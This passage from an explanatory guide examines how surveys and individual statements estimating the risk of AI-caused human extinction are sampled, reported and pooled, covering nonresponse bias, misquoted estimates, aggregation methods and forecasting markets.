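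The result also depends on how the answers are sorted into categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in her article for RAI UK that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group, with 4.0% of the answers, was worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values. The development of very advanced AI accounted for 2.0%, and humans losing their agency, which is closer to the "disempowerment" in the AI Impacts question, accounted for 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 10.4% of the answers, since one answer could go into as many as three categories. That would be about the same share as malicious use. But other categories can be merged too, and nearly a quarter of the answers concerned some form of malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use.

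There is still some tension between the surveys. A person who ranked worries by expected harm would put a 5% chance of losing everyone alive ahead of misinformation. Most researchers evidently don't rank their worries that way, and few people do. Researchers may care more about problems they can already see, or about those that their own work affects. Or many of them may not hold the 5% very firmly, and give it only when a survey requires a number. Asking the same researchers both questions, in random order, would show how many of those who give extinction a 10% chance or more also name it as their greatest worry.

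## Checking who answered and which numbers were reported

Two studies can ask the same question and still not be comparable if one surveyed a cross-section of a profession and the other surveyed an audience that already agreed with the speaker. Headlines can also misstate what a study's numbers mean, so a reviewer has to check both who answered and what the researchers found.

### The 85% who didn't answer

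For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from papers at six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the addresses failed. Grace and colleagues report that 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 researchers (15%) answered.

Among the 15% of invitees who answered, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the other 85% would have done so, to about 91%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, but any figure in between depends on an assumption about the people who didn't reply. A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

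A response rate of 15% is fairly normal for this kind of survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The University College London survey had a rate of 4%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. One reader commenting on AI Impacts' online summary of the results pointed out that several leading medical journals want response rates above 60%.

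Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers who had been invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction, and that some made respondents assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the email because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspects that those who reply are more junior or more eager to be heard. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the survey and regretted it because the questions didn't explain how AI would cause extinction.

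Dietterich's refusal is the most worrying of the three, because his reason for declining was closely connected to what he would have answered. If many sceptics did the same, the results exaggerate researchers' concern. His point about assumptions matters less, because only the five-outcome question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and its mean was lower than those of the three extinction questions.

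Mitchell was right that the sample leaned junior. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers whose work had been cited 1,000 times or more responded at only 69% of the overall rate, and industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Highly cited respondents gave much the same answers as everyone else, so reaching more of them might not have changed the results. But that assumes the highly cited researchers who declined think like those who answered.

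Two other differences between respondents and non-respondents probably had small effects. The share of women among respondents was 66% of their share among non-respondents, and women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But women made up only about a tenth of the field, so if their answers averaged 5 points lower than men's, correcting the mix would lower the mean by about 0.2 points. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave higher extinction estimates, so this bias would have made the results too low.

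Mitchell also criticised the list for leaving out conferences on AI ethics. Even a perfect response rate wouldn't have fixed this. The omission probably had a modest effect on the overall result, unless those conferences would have added thousands of names.

### The survey's defence

AI Impacts' invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so people who had never heard of the survey could hardly have joined or avoided it because of their views on extinction. But some had heard of it, and the emails named the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of press.

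The team also offered each participant $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. In an earlier test with two small groups, the group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate. Payment should reduce this kind of bias, since it gives people a reason to take part even if the subject bores them. Larger payments may not help further. When a reader suggested offering $100 to a smaller random sample, the team replied that $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate in the previous round.

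Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Each version of the extinction questions went to only some respondents, which some critics mistook for most respondents skipping them. AI Impacts calculated that the medians would stay at 5% even if the missing respondents were always the least concerned ones.

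That calculation leaves out 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third, so most of them probably left for other reasons. But if all 492 would have given the extremely bad outcome less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall below 5%.

The defence is also weaker for the 2022 round, which only 73% of participants finished. Of the 738 participants, 559 answered the five-outcome question, and 48% of those gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%. If everyone who didn't answer would have given it less than 10%, the share among all participants would be 36%. Some of the apparent fall in concern between 2022 and 2023 could therefore be due to fewer people dropping out in 2023.

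The most persuasive part of AI Impacts' reply is that researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Only 10.3% of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. Even if all of them had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, 31% of the other respondents would have done so too.

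### Working the correction

Suppose that people who would give 10% or more are *k* times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. If their true share of the population is *p*, their share of the answers is

*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

Solving for the true share gives

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

With *s* at 38% and *k* at 3, this is 0.38 / (0.38 + 3 × 0.62), or about 17%. The table applies the same formula to other values of *k* and to the 58% who gave at least 5%. In each column, *k* compares the people counted there with everyone else.

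| Concerned people's chance of answering, relative to others | True share giving 10% or more | True share giving 5% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 48% | 67% |
| Equally likely | 38% | 58% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 29% | 48% |
| Twice as likely | 23% | 41% |
| 3 times as likely | 17% | 32% |

A threefold difference in response rates would be very large. With an overall response rate of 15%, it would mean that about 34% of concerned researchers answered and only 11% of the rest, although the invitation didn't mention risk. Another participant in the online discussion found even a twofold difference surprising. The largest differences between demographic groups were a factor of around 1.5, and this person thought opinions could reasonably have a similar effect, in either direction.

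That guess seems sensible, and if it is right, the best-known number, the median of 5%, may be too high. The median falls below 5% once the share giving at least 5% drops below half, which happens when *k* exceeds 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4. That would be a fairly ordinary amount of bias. The published shares don't show how far the median would fall, but the anonymised answers are public, so a reviewer can reweight them to find out.

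Means can be corrected too. If *R* is the response rate, the mean for everyone invited is

*R* × (respondents' mean) + (1 − *R*) × (non-respondents' mean).

Respondents averaged 16.2% on the general extinction question. If the 85% who didn't respond would have averaged 8%, the mean for everyone would be 0.15 × 16.2% + 0.85 × 8%, or 9.2%. The assumed 8% has more than five times the weight of the measured 16.2% in this calculation.

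AI Impacts' evidence rules out that committed safety advocates produced the result by responding in large numbers, and it makes it unlikely that sceptics declined en masse. It doesn't rule out that people who find such questions worthwhile were somewhat more likely to answer. Even among people who had barely thought about AI's social effects, those who find long-range speculation silly may have been less willing to respond. The matching medians are also weak evidence of similar views, because so many people answer exactly 5% that two groups can have the same median even if one is noticeably more worried.

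It is still hard to conclude from these numbers that researchers as a group are unconcerned. Even with a threefold difference, one researcher in six would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

The best way to settle this would be to find out what non-respondents think. In 2024, AI Impacts added a link that let people explain why they were declining. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including slower AI progress and less attention to present-day problems. The survey's team has also suggested paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether their answers differ. Another option would be to phone a few hundred randomly chosen non-respondents and ask them one question, which would be more informative than several thousand extra emails even if only half responded.

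### Samples that select themselves

The 2026 Harvard study is an extreme case of self-selection. Its 89 participants had come to a public lecture based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their mean answer was 50.5% on a question adapted from one on which AI researchers averaged 16.2%. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of MIRI, gave the lecture. He also co-wrote the study with Greg Kestin, the physicist who moderated the discussion.

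About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 filled in the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match 89 who did both. The organisers changed the wording and answer format slightly, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap came from the audience. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also includes a cleaner comparison, because one statement had exactly the same wording as in two earlier polls. Before the talk, 93% of participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have changed in the meantime, but the type of person who attends such a lecture is more likely to explain most of the difference.

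The gap between this audience and the AI researchers was already 34 points before Soares spoke, and the event itself had a much smaller effect. After an hour of argument and questions, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Some of the rise may have been politeness, since people had just listened to a speaker argue for a high number. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

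Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience was self-selected, and their before-and-after comparison is useful whatever the audience's starting point. But it would be a mistake to list 50% in a table as the view of "the public" or "Harvard".

Surveys of AI safety specialists have a less obvious version of the same problem. People rarely devote a career to preventing something they consider impossible, so specialists are more likely than other people to be concerned about AI risk. A survey of a safety conference would therefore overrepresent concerned people even if everyone there responded, though this doesn't mean the specialists are wrong.

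Sceptics also often decline to give a number. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, considers any estimate a wild guess and calls doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Lists that show LeCun at about zero treat this comparison as a probability. Leaving him out can also distort the average. If five people say 20% and five others refuse to answer but would have said 0.1%, the average of the published numbers is 20%, while the average across all ten people would be about 10%.

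Some people at the other end also refuse to give a percentage. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of them, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, although the title of the book he wrote with Soares makes his position fairly clear. A list of p(doom) figures is therefore a sample of people who are famous, have an opinion, and are willing to express it as a number. It has no response rate because nobody drew up a list of people to ask.

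### What Hubinger and Hinton said

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He considered the extinction risk from present chatbots low, but worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves.

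This estimate is better than most that individuals give because it has a defined outcome and a deadline, and it is clear whose estimate it is. A reviewer should record it as "more than 10%", since the post gives no upper limit.

The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports Hubinger's estimate accurately in the body. However, the summary at the top attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" instead of Hubinger alone, and moves the deadline about six years earlier, to "this decade". The summary may have combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, although Coxon gave no probability. If the risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030, or less if Hubinger expects most of the danger to come later.

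The next day the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on machine learning, about this estimate. NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* reports that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, brought up the figure first, asking if he would put the risk of extinction from AI in the next ten years above 10%. Hinton replied that nobody knows how to estimate this, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

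Finding someone else's number reasonable is different from producing one. Hinton might have said the same about 5% or 20%. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), an Argentine report, treats the 10% as a level he wouldn't rule out, not as a prediction, but International Business Times lists "Hinton's 10%" beside Hubinger's figure. A reviewer who entered both as independent estimates would count Hubinger's number twice.

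Hinton's earlier estimates covered a different period. *Geoffrey Hinton avertizează*, a Romanian report from 2024, says he put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades. (Its headline gives only the 20%.) At a constant yearly risk, that would be about 3.5% to 7% within one decade. So if he does now put the chance at 10% within a decade, his concern has grown, even though the two numbers look similar. This would fit his comments in Infobae, which quotes him as having shortened his time scale from 30–50 years to 10–20, and now to perhaps ten or less. But in August 2026 he again gave 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

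Other figures on the usual lists refer to different outcomes as well as different dates. Scribner lists an estimate of 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for "a catastrophic outcome", which needn't be extinction. International Business Times wrongly describes this range and the estimates from Hinton, Hubinger and Yudkowsky as different numbers on the same claim. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate is 99.99% in Scribner's article and 99% elsewhere, a 100-fold difference in the chance of avoiding doom.

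Individual statements can show what influential people are willing to say in public and when they changed their minds. These statements shouldn't be averaged with survey results.

### From the study to the headline

According to Scientific American, news outlets ran headlines in January 2024 saying that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That is a fair attempt at describing a median, but people can easily restate it as a different claim.

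One mistake is to report that "5% of researchers" expect AI to wipe out humanity, which confuses a share of people with a probability. If 5% of researchers were certain of extinction and the rest thought it impossible, the median probability would be 0%. In the 2023 survey, more than half of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and very few were certain. A reviewer can usually catch the mistake by checking whether the percentage refers to people or to a probability.

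A second is that "the average researcher" gives 5%. Many readers will take this to be the mean, which was much higher. Mixing medians and means can also create or exaggerate a difference between studies. The Harvard audience's median estimate was ten times the AI researchers' median, but its mean was only about three times their mean. Comparing the audience's mean with the researchers' median would also give a tenfold gap, which someone might present as a difference in averages.

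A third problem is describing the results as being about "extinction" alone, since the AI Impacts questions also cover disempowerment, which could leave billions of people alive. Even Grace and colleagues head their discussion of the results "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", though they give the full wording in the text. AI Impacts notes that the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind, so people asked about each separately might not give answers that add up to their combined answer.

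Context can also make a number misleading. Scribner's article on how AI could kill everyone includes a chart of experts' estimates for "catastrophic harm" by 2030, with figures as high as 21.5%. The estimates come from the Delphi study of 272 experts, which set its threshold for catastrophe far below the death of a tenth of humanity. The chart is labelled correctly, but a reader who has just learned what p(doom) means could easily mistake 21.5% for a p(doom) estimate.

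### The panel's mistaken probabilities

Researchers sometimes misreport their own results. In its first findings, published in November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. However, its panel had been predicting the results of a future vote rather than estimating the probability of each outcome.

Critics raised two objections. The first was that the 28% couldn't be the chance that the slow scenario would come true as written. The panel would vote on whether slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched events, so "slow" would also cover a future with less progress than that scenario described, such as one without household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher. The institute soon agreed to add that panel members were choosing the best match.

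The second objection, that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability at all, took longer to settle. In principle, a reader could work back from one to the other. Suppose a member expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a share *b* to choose it if progress isn't. If their prediction is *s*, their probability of rapid progress is

*p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

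With a prediction of 23%, the answer depends heavily on how much the member trusts the panel.

| Would choose "rapid" if it happens | Would choose "rapid" if it doesn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The panel didn't supply *a* and *b*, so nobody can recover the probability from the published figure.

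The institute asked indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the predictions. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario.

New wording can't correct the answers already given. The question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had mistakenly given his own probability of rapid progress instead of predicting the vote. Others may have done the same, so the 23% probably combines answers to two different questions. Asking members for both answers would have avoided this.

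The original version also appeared in the press. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* presented the result as the odds that experts gave to the technology companies' timeline. A reviewer who relied on such an article could use 23% as the probability of rapid progress when combining the panel's conditional forecasts of catastrophe, which would make the combined estimate wrong.

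### A checklist for judging a study

1. Find out how the researchers chose whom to invite, how many people they reached and how many answered. If they shared an open link or surveyed an audience, the result describes only the people who took part.
2. Read the invitation. Consider who would be especially keen to answer it, and who would delete it.
3. Look for a comparison with non-respondents. Then recalculate the main result on the assumption that concerned people were 1.5 and 3 times as likely to answer, and also that they were less likely to.
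4. Compare the number of people who saw the question with the number who answered it.
5. Copy the outcome, deadline and any condition from the questionnaire itself, never from a headline or an abstract.
6. Write down whether each figure is a median, a mean, a share of people or a prediction about other people's answers.
7. For a statement by an individual, find the original words and check who first suggested the number. Keep ranges and limits such as "more than 10%" as they are.
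8. Check for a corrected or later version before entering anything.

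## Combining many estimates into one figure

Even when a study passes every check described so far, someone must decide how to summarise its dozens or thousands of separate answers. People in the same group disagree so widely about the risk of extinction from AI that this decision can change the result more than the choice of whom to ask.

### The spread inside one group

In the 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters gave a final probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. The superforecasters' median and the AI experts' median differed by only a factor of eight.

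Half of the superforecasters answered 0.38% or less. On an ordinary graph running from 0% to 100%, their answers form a single clump at the bottom, so they appear to agree. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, the same answers spread across most of the chart.

The 29 AI experts' answers were closer together. Apart from two outliers, their answers for 2100 ran from about one in a thousand to near certainty, but their answers for 2030 covered roughly ten orders of magnitude. The 15 general existential-risk specialists agreed most closely, with answers for 2100 mostly within one or two orders of magnitude of each other.

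Some of this spread probably doesn't reflect real disagreement, since few people have a feel for probabilities this small. But some ways of averaging give the gap between 0.0000001% and 0.001% as much weight as the gap between 0.01% and 50%.

### Three averages of the same answers

The median and the arithmetic mean are familiar by now. The third candidate is the geometric mean of odds, which many forecasters prefer. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so 10% becomes 1/9. To pool *n* answers, multiply their odds, take the *n*th root and convert the result back into a probability:

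*G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *oₙ*)^(1/*n*), pooled probability = *G*/(1 + *G*).

Pooling forecasts with the geometric mean of their odds, rather than of their probabilities, ensures that the pooled chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. If two people put the chance of an event at 10% and 50%, the geometric mean of their probabilities is 22% that it will happen and 67% that it won't, which total only 89%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a 25% chance that it will happen and a 75% chance that it won't.

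Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The table shows the three averages and what happens to them when one person changes their answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 12.2% | 1% | 0.41% |
| Lowest becomes one in a trillion | 12.2% | 1% | 0.026% |
| Lowest becomes zero | 12.2% | 1% | 0% |
| Highest becomes 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 0.63% |

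The mean of the original answers is 30 times their geometric mean of odds, which depends heavily on the lowest answer. The geometric mean falls about sixteenfold if one person's answer changes from one in a million to one in a trillion, and a single answer of zero makes it zero regardless of the other answers.

Some superforecasters answered zero, so the group's geometric mean is exactly zero unless the reviewer replaces those answers with another number. The choice of replacement can change the result a lot. If eight of the 88 had answered zero, treating each zero as one in a million would give pooled odds more than six times as high as treating it as one in a quadrillion.

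### Choosing between them

Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge. One puts the chance of it collapsing today at 50%, and the other puts it at one in a trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in a million, which is safe enough to drive across. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 25%. Most people would stay off the bridge, and they would be right, because one engineer has presumably made a serious mistake and nobody knows which one.

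The arithmetic mean is best justified when exactly one forecaster has the right model of the world and each is equally likely to be that person. The probability of the event is then the average of their probabilities. The mean also suits decisions in which the expected loss is proportional to the probability.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each forecaster has noticed some evidence that the others missed. It fits well with Bayes' rule because both multiply odds. Suppose two people at 1% and 50% see new evidence that both think should double the odds. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether they pool before or after updating. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, pooling first gives 40.6% and updating first gives 34.3%.

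Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reasonably reply that the inconsistency comes from keeping the weights fixed after the evidence appears. The person at 50% thought this evidence was more likely to appear than the person at 1% did, so their estimate should get more weight once it does. Weighting each person in proportion to the probability they gave the evidence raises the 34.3% to exactly 40.6%.

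Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, compare pooling with what an ideal Bayesian would conclude after hearing everyone's opinion. Under certain assumptions, geometric pooling can give the same answer as the Bayesian. Under standard assumptions, if everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, arithmetic pooling can match the Bayesian's answer only in trivial cases.

In tests on real questions, the geometric mean of odds has mostly beaten the mean and the median, but not by much. It beat both when Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 people had answered. It also beat both on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better). However, *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*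 reports an older data set in which the arithmetic mean beat the geometric mean, apparently of probabilities rather than odds.

None of this evidence covers the very small probabilities that matter here. The Metaculus comparison used forecasts between 1% and 99%, where the methods usually give similar results. Whether to use the geometric mean for extinction estimates depends on whether a person who answers one in a trillion knows something that a person who answers one in a million doesn't, and the comparison can't show that.

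The median avoids the problem because tiny answers can't move it, but it can also hide a large, worried minority. If 51 people say 0.1% and 49 say 90%, the median is 0.1%, which doesn't show that nearly half the group expects a disaster.

Some forecasters "extremise" the pooled figure, which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. They reason that each person has only part of the evidence and so stays too close to 50%. In the example above, a power of 1.5 would cut 0.41% to 0.026%, and a power of 2.5 would cut it to about one in a million. A reviewer needs a long record of resolved questions to choose the power, and even that can mislead. Metaculus users were underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a correction that suited the early years would have been too strong later. No such record exists for extinction, so extremising is best avoided there.

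### Why the medical method doesn't carry over

When medical trials disagree by more than chance would explain, reviewers usually pool them with a random-effects meta-analysis. They assume that the trials' true effects vary around an average μ with variance τ². To estimate μ, they take a weighted average of the trials' results, giving a trial with standard error *sᵢ* the weight 1/(*sᵢ*² + τ²).

Anyone can enter surveys of AI risk into the same software. The mean was 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023, with a standard error of 0.6 points, and 34% at the 2026 summit, with a standard error of about 3.1 points. Pooling these means ignoring, for the moment, that the questions had different deadlines and causes. The two results are so far apart that the usual estimate of τ is about 12 points, much larger than either standard error. The studies therefore get nearly equal weights, and the pooled risk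 is about 25%.

That figure gives 59 summit attendees almost as much weight as 1,321 researchers. If the organisers surveyed another summit and got the same result, the pooled risk would rise to about 28%, even though nobody had changed their mind. In medicine, μ describes the average effect of a treatment across settings like the ones in the trials, but here it describes the average opinion of a population that doesn't exist, made up half of AI researchers and half of summit attendees.

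The standard error of the pooled figure would also be misleading, because the method assumes that the studies' errors are independent, and these two groups may well share some errors.

### How little a large crowd can add

There is a simple way to see how much shared error costs. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation *r*. The variance of the error in their average is then

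σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

For *m* independent forecasters it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu credit this formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). The table applies it to groups of three sizes, the largest of which matches the number of people who took the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

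| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 2,778 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, the 2,778 forecasters together provide about as much information as three independent ones. Ten of them would provide most of that information. With a correlation of *r*, a group of any size provides no more information than 1/*r* independent forecasters.

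Nobody knows the right value of *r*, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for AI extinction, but 0.3 may be too low. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied professional forecasts of the US economy going back to 1968. Averaging more economists' forecasts reduced the error, but there was little benefit beyond the fifth economist. The squared error levelled off at about 80% of a single economist's for growth and 60% for inflation. When all errors are equally correlated, that floor equals *r*, so *r* was about 0.8 for growth and 0.6 for inflation. Averaging just two equally accurate forecasters with independent errors would have reduced the squared error further, to 50%.

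Higher correlations are easy to find, but they are between forecasters' opinions rather than their errors. Broomell and Budescu cite an average correlation of 0.60 among 13 *Time* magazine managers and sales staff who forecast the magazine's advertising pages, and correlations of up to 0.97 among sports forecasters. Two excellent forecasters will have highly correlated opinions because both are close to the truth, even if their errors are unrelated.

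The idea of correlated errors is also a little odd when there is only one event. Economists make a new forecast every quarter, so a reviewer can measure how their errors correlate. For extinction, the correlation *r* has to describe the reviewer's own uncertainty. If learning that one AI researcher's estimate was far too high would make the reviewer trust the next researcher's estimate much less, the reviewer is assuming a high correlation.

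Correlated errors limit how accurately a large survey can estimate the risk, but surveying different kinds of people helps. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each of two large groups and 0.2 between them. One group alone is as informative as about 1.7 independent forecasters, and an equal mix of the two is as informative as 2.5. A reviewer with money for one more study would learn more from surveying a few dozen people with an unusual background than from surveying another thousand machine-learning authors.

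### Giving some people more weight

If some forecasters are better than others, a pooled estimate can give them more weight. On Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds from 0.130 to 0.116, a bigger gain than switching between the three averages produced.

For extinction, the combined figure depends largely on how a reviewer weights the estimates. Weighting by expertise is not neutral, because the result depends on what counts as expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who were least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe, so a reviewer who counts knowledge of AI safety as expertise will get a higher figure. One who counts forecasting skill will get a lower figure, because superforecasters are less worried.

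Weighting forecasters by their track records would be fairer, but as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, experts have no record of predicting artificial general intelligence, so nobody can check their calibration on it. Weighting them by their accuracy on short-range questions would help only if that skill carries over to forecasts for 2100.

### The 1.6% estimate

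*Dissolving AI Risk* tries to combine a community's opinions into one figure, and it shows how much the result depends on the method. Its author, who writes as Froolow, started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires a chain of steps. For example, people must have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems, safe versions must be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and a power-seeking system must succeed in disempowering humanity. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree, and asked them for the probability of each step given the earlier ones.

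Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then used a program to pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and roughly one in 20 was 50% or more. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

The low products are so common because a low answer lowers a product more than a high answer can raise it. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. Changing one step to 10% cuts the result to 0.8%, while changing it to 100% raises the result to 7.8%. This part of the argument is correct, and it is a useful warning to anyone who multiplies six best guesses without accounting for how unsure they were about each.

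The 1.6% itself is much less reliable. Readers of the essay objected that Froolow's program mixed different people's answers as if they were unrelated. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of three steps and another gives 90%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives risks of 0.1% and 73%, which average 36.5%. If each step's answer is instead drawn at random from either person, the products average only 12.5%, because most of them mix low and high answers. When Froolow multiplied each survey respondent's own answers together, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%.

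The choice of average is a bigger problem. Froolow interprets the products as possible worlds, each with its own level of risk, and concludes that we probably live in a low-risk one. If so, the overall chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean across those worlds. About 7.6% of the products were above 35%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to that mean, more than Froolow's 1.6%. Froolow defended the geometric mean only as a weak preference and regarded the whole distribution as the real finding, which is fair, but people remember the 1.6%.

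It is also sensitive to a few respondents. In response to a reader's question, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step, which raised the 1.6% figure to about 7%. Froolow had also needed to adjust answers of 0% and 100%, and changed them to 1% and 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

The choice of model also affects the combined figure. Someone with no idea about any of six steps to catastrophe might answer 50% to each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. If the survey had instead listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same answers would have produced a 98.4% chance of doom. Carlsmith's chain is a sensible way to think through one route to catastrophe, but it leaves out the others, and a long chain of required steps gives undecided respondents a low estimate of risk. In *What are the odds?*,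 Grossi (2025) raises a related concern about a model with several layers of protection against AI catastrophe. He argues that, for a person with no view either way, the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears.

### Forecasting sites and betting markets

A convenient alternative is to use a site that already pools estimates, such as Metaculus. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Metaculus users in March 2026 gave a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

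Other Metaculus questions have produced very different numbers. At one time, users put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 0.3%, while their answers to a separate series of questions implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Both estimates could be right, since a 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive. But together they imply that only about one in 40 such collapses would end in extinction, and it seems unlikely that many users believed that.

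The incentives are poor too. Metaculus users compete for scores and medals, which, like prize money, would be useless to someone who correctly predicted extinction. Some users have joked about forecasting low for that reason.

Betting markets have the same problem. A "Yes" share typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, but even a trader who is 90% sure of extinction has no financial reason to buy one, because they couldn't collect the money if it happened. *Probability of AI Caused Disaster* points out that this gives traders a reason to bet on "No" instead.

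That should push the price to zero, but traders have little reason to correct it. If Yes shares in extinction by the end of 2040 cost 10 cents, a No share costs 90 cents and pays $1 in 14 years, a return of about 0.75% a year. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* makes this point about Manifold, where people bet with play money, and adds that traders can earn more elsewhere. Because traders have little to gain from correcting the price in either direction, it can settle almost anywhere. *AI Doom Markets* describes such markets as polls in which people with more play money get more votes.

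The organisers of the 2022 tournament worked around this by paying mostly for other things. According to Astral Codex Ten, these included forecasts of events on the way to extinction, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. Markets could also take bets on smaller disasters. Most traders would survive an AI disaster that killed a million people, so they could collect on a correct bet, which would make the price informative.

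A reviewer should list figures from these sites separately, with the date and the exact question, and shouldn't pool them with surveys.

### What to report

Giving AI researchers, safety specialists, superforecasters and the public a row each is far more informative than blending all four into one figure, which would depend on how many surveys of each group happen to exist.

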